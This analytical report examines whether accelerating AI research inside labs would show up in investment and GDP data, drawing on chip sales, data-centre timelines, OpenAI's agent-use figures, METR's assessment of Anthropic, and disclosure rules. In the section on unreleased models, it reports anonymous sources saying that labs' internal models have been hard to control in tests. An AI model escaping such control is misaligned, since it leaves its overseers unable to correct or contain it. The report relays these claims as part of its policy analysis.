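The cost of research is another reason to doubt that it could accelerate for long without showing in GDP. Research on this scale costs billions of dollars, which a lab has to get from customers or investors. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue and the revenue pays for more computing. OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, while its computing power grew 9.5-fold. A lab that kept its best models to itself would give up some of that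 revenue and might not be able to afford the next generation of chips.

This argument is weaker because investors can pay for research before there is anything to sell. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, finance most of the labs' spending.

The argument is weaker still once the chips are in place. The server rack in the earlier example cost about $4.5 million to install but only $190,000 a year to run. A company that owned it could keep using it for research at about 4% of the original cost each year, plus researchers' pay, although it would give up the income it could have earned by renting the rack out. A lab that rents has to keep paying, but under a five-year lease it owes the money whether it uses the computing for customers or research. The need for money makes a long, hidden buildup difficult, but it would do little to stop a lab that already had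 the chips and enough cash for another year.

### What each view predicts for investment

If computing is the bottleneck, data-center investment should rise before and during an acceleration in AI research, and the acceleration would end soon after investment stopped rising. Epoch AI expects progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure, and AI to take over a large part of ordinary work before it can fully automate research. Both would be obvious in economic statistics.

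Forethought's view also fits with high investment before research accelerates, because labs first need enough chips to develop AI that can do research and then to run many copies of it. Today's data-center boom is therefore not evidence for either side. The predictions differ once the acceleration starts, because Forethought thinks research can then speed up greatly without a matching rise in investment.

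An intermediate view is that a fixed stock of chips allows a large but limited gain. With elasticities of 0.71 to 0.83, a hundredfold rise in AI labor makes research four to six times as fast, before accounting for problems getting harder. Research inside a lab could speed up this much without any change in the investment figures.

A speedup from software alone would probably raise investment eventually. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to increase the return on buying chips, so companies would want more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the loop in which AI improves AI software from slower loops in which it improves chip technology and chip production. The slower loops would require factories and equipment, which statisticians count as investment.

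A lab can use a better model for research almost immediately, but builders start work on a new data center an average of 11 months after it is planned, according to figures from Brandsaas and colleagues. If the acceleration in research lasted less than a year, most of the data centers planned in response would not yet be under construction when it ended. Orders for servers could rise sooner if there were finished buildings to house the servers and manufacturers had chips to sell.

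## Other evidence of research inside AI companies

If AI research can speed up months before investment changes, outsiders need other records to notice it. Chip sales and the size of individual data centers show how much computing power companies have. There is less evidence of how researchers use that computing power and how much the AI has improved, and nearly all of it comes from the companies' own disclosures.

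### Chip sales and individual sites

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's H100. Signs that growth has slowed further are not statistically significant, and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia has just begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin.

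The investment data are roughly consistent with this growth rate. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, a 2.5-fold annual rise in new capacity implies about a 1.9-fold rise in chip spending. The above-trend estimate of US data-center investment rose from about $200 billion a year in late 2025 to $290 billion two quarters later, a pace of about 2.1-fold a year. The chip figure is worldwide, while the investment figure covers buildings and computers in the US, but both reflect much the same boom.

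Epoch AI has to estimate chip sales because manufacturers often don't publish them. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, it uses financial reports and analysts' estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's January 2026 release put the total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, but its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Recent totals can therefore change a lot, though some of this difference may be sales that companies had not yet reported in early January.

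Records of individual data centers show where the computing is and often which company uses it. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents that month and 300,000 in June 2025. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had roughly 700,000 by mid-2026, along with 1.1 gigawatts of power, and its capital costs were $35 billion. That cost equals 7% to 11% of a year's US data-center investment, although Amazon spent it over more than a year.

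In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first by power among operating sites, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. IT power covers only the computing equipment, so it can't be compared directly with New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts if that figure includes cooling.

Large sites matter for research because they make it easier to train more capable models. But a site's tenant can change. Epoch AI's table of record holders lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in 2024, although Anthropic did not rent it until May 2026, apparently because the table shows current users beside past dates. Even readers who know the correct tenant can't tell from that how many of the chips serve customers.

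### From purchase to research result

Building a new data center and training a new model there takes years, but installing new chips in a finished one and training a model on them can take under a year. The figures below are averages and assumptions from different projects. The first two come from Brandsaas and colleagues' project records, and the others from Epoch AI's estimates of installation delays and of how long OpenAI took to train GPT-4.5.

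| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From plan to start of construction | 11 months |
| Construction of a $1 billion project | 19 months |
| From sale of chips to working servers | 3 to 6 months |
| A long training run | 3 to 5.5 months |

If each step starts only after the previous one ends, a model appears about three to three and a half years after the company plans the data center, and six months to a year after it buys the chips. In practice the steps overlap because companies open large sites in stages. The New Carlisle site had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 470,000 at the end of that year and 700,000 by mid-2026. Small experiments also take far less time than a long training run, so new chips can contribute to research almost as soon as they are running.

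Labs therefore probably trained the strongest models of late 2026 mostly on chips that companies had bought by the spring. The surge in computer investment in the third quarter of 2026 is better evidence about the computing available for research in 2027.

### How much AI the researchers use

Researchers can change how they use existing chips much faster than a company can buy new ones. OpenAI published a first set of figures on this in September 2026 and a second in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. In both, OpenAI values its research staff's use of AI agents at list prices, which an outside customer would pay. The table combines OpenAI's August figures with the October figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September column is calculated from the growth rates EconoTimes gives.

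| Daily use of agents per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in two months. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis, Emberson finds the same pace among OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

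At $2 an hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day. A thousand researchers each spending that much a day would use 50,000 H100s, or about 3% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The actual cost per researcher is lower because list prices normally include a profit, but the average is well above the median because the heaviest users spend much more. OpenAI could therefore quadruple this kind of research computing in two months with chips it already had, and the increase would not appear in the investment data.

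Some of the increase in spending may not reflect extra work. OpenAI notes that spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models or when the agents behave differently. Its definition of "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures also exclude the chips that run experiments and train models, so they can't replace an estimate of total research compute.

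### What the agents achieve

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

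The agents have probably improved, but these numbers may overstate or understate the gain because researchers choose which tasks to give them. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and it would understate the improvement if they began handing over harder work. An agent can also complete a task without making a discovery. In OpenAI's September analysis, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

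The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. In the pseudonymous forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the November charts as showing that experiments per researcher then nearly leveled off, while lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold. Researchers may have run short of computing power for experiments, as Epoch AI's bottleneck argument predicts. Alternatively, agents may produce a lot of code that research doesn't need, or researchers may now run fewer but better experiments.

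OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its headcount. In the earlier formula with equal weights, Y = L^0.5 × K^0.5, losing 30% of computing cuts the pace of research to 84% of its previous level, and losing 40% of labor cuts it to 77%. If researchers consider either loss as bad as losing the agents, the agents make research about 20% to 30% faster.

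The answers are hypothetical, and surveys of this kind have a poor record. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk (METR 2026). METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

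The most detailed outside evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

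METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

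METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of it. If METR is right, an analyst watching only for faster compute growth would have missed a doubling in the pace of progress at a leading lab. Training compute could still have been growing quickly throughout, because METR found only that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change.

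Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. In the formula he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a lab doubles both its labor and its computing, the pace doubles, with labor contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing a factor of 1.37. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once extra research compute is counted. His argument depends on Anthropic having responded to the incentive to add that compute. Its spending on computing and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but that total includes the cost of serving customers.

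Data on how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety work might have helped settle the disagreement. METR had planned to check this split, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to Bot Mutiny, its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most here.

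### Models that nobody can buy

Part of the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only in models the company has not released. With those models included, it is hard to read the company's progress as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. The public models alone could be read that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's tests of public models and warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

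The gap between internal and public models may be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. According to the sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

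The sources are anonymous and don't say how much stronger the models are. But there is public evidence of the models' ability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems. Experts can check a proof even if the model that found it is unreleased.

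In these cases, product sales have already stopped reflecting capability. A company that never released such a model could still earn money from it indirectly. Mills describes a proposal to keep frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders could then learn something about the products from revenue, but little about the model behind them.

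An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The company had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Such a delay would slow research while the investment figures stayed high.

### Measures for automated AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses indicators that could track how far AI has taken over AI research. Two of these would fill gaps in the investment data:

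- **How a company divides its computing by use.** Total investment can't distinguish a lab that gives half its chips to research from one that gives three-quarters. This split can.
- **Spending on computing relative to staff.** If AI is replacing research labor, a lab should spend more on computing for each dollar of pay.

Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day. Using $600 worth of agents a day adds 15% to that cost, and using $2,400 worth adds 60%. OpenAI's November report includes a ratio of this type, agent use relative to human labor costs. The ratio can also rise because models become more expensive or a lab runs bigger experiments, so it is most useful alongside a measure of results.

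Research results are the hardest to measure. OpenAI writes that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to connect to research progress. It adds that agents' success rate could be a more useful measure but is complex to develop and validate. No single measure is likely to be enough, but a sharp rise in agent use, a larger share of computing for research and faster improvement in unreleased models would together be much stronger evidence than any one alone.

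### What companies have to disclose

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper examine how the US and EU rules of 2025 treat AI that companies use internally. They find that the scope of the rules is unclear for internal systems, that one-time assessments can miss later changes, and that regulators know much less than the companies do.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Developers do not have to include how much computing they use for research. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

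Companies disclosed much of the new evidence in 2026 voluntarily. OpenAI argued in September that the law should require it and other companies to track publicly how far AI is improving AI, and said it would keep reporting "even without such a requirement". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI repeated its proposal for published indicators in November but gave no date for its next update.

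Companies can also set thresholds for themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful to outsiders only if someone independent can check it, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review too.

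Anthropic's recent listing on Nasdaq should improve the economic data, because US public companies must report their finances every quarter. BEA uses such reports, so it can now include Anthropic's research spending in the national accounts before the annual surveys arrive. But Anthropic doesn't have to break down its computing in these reports into experiments, training and the agents its researchers use.
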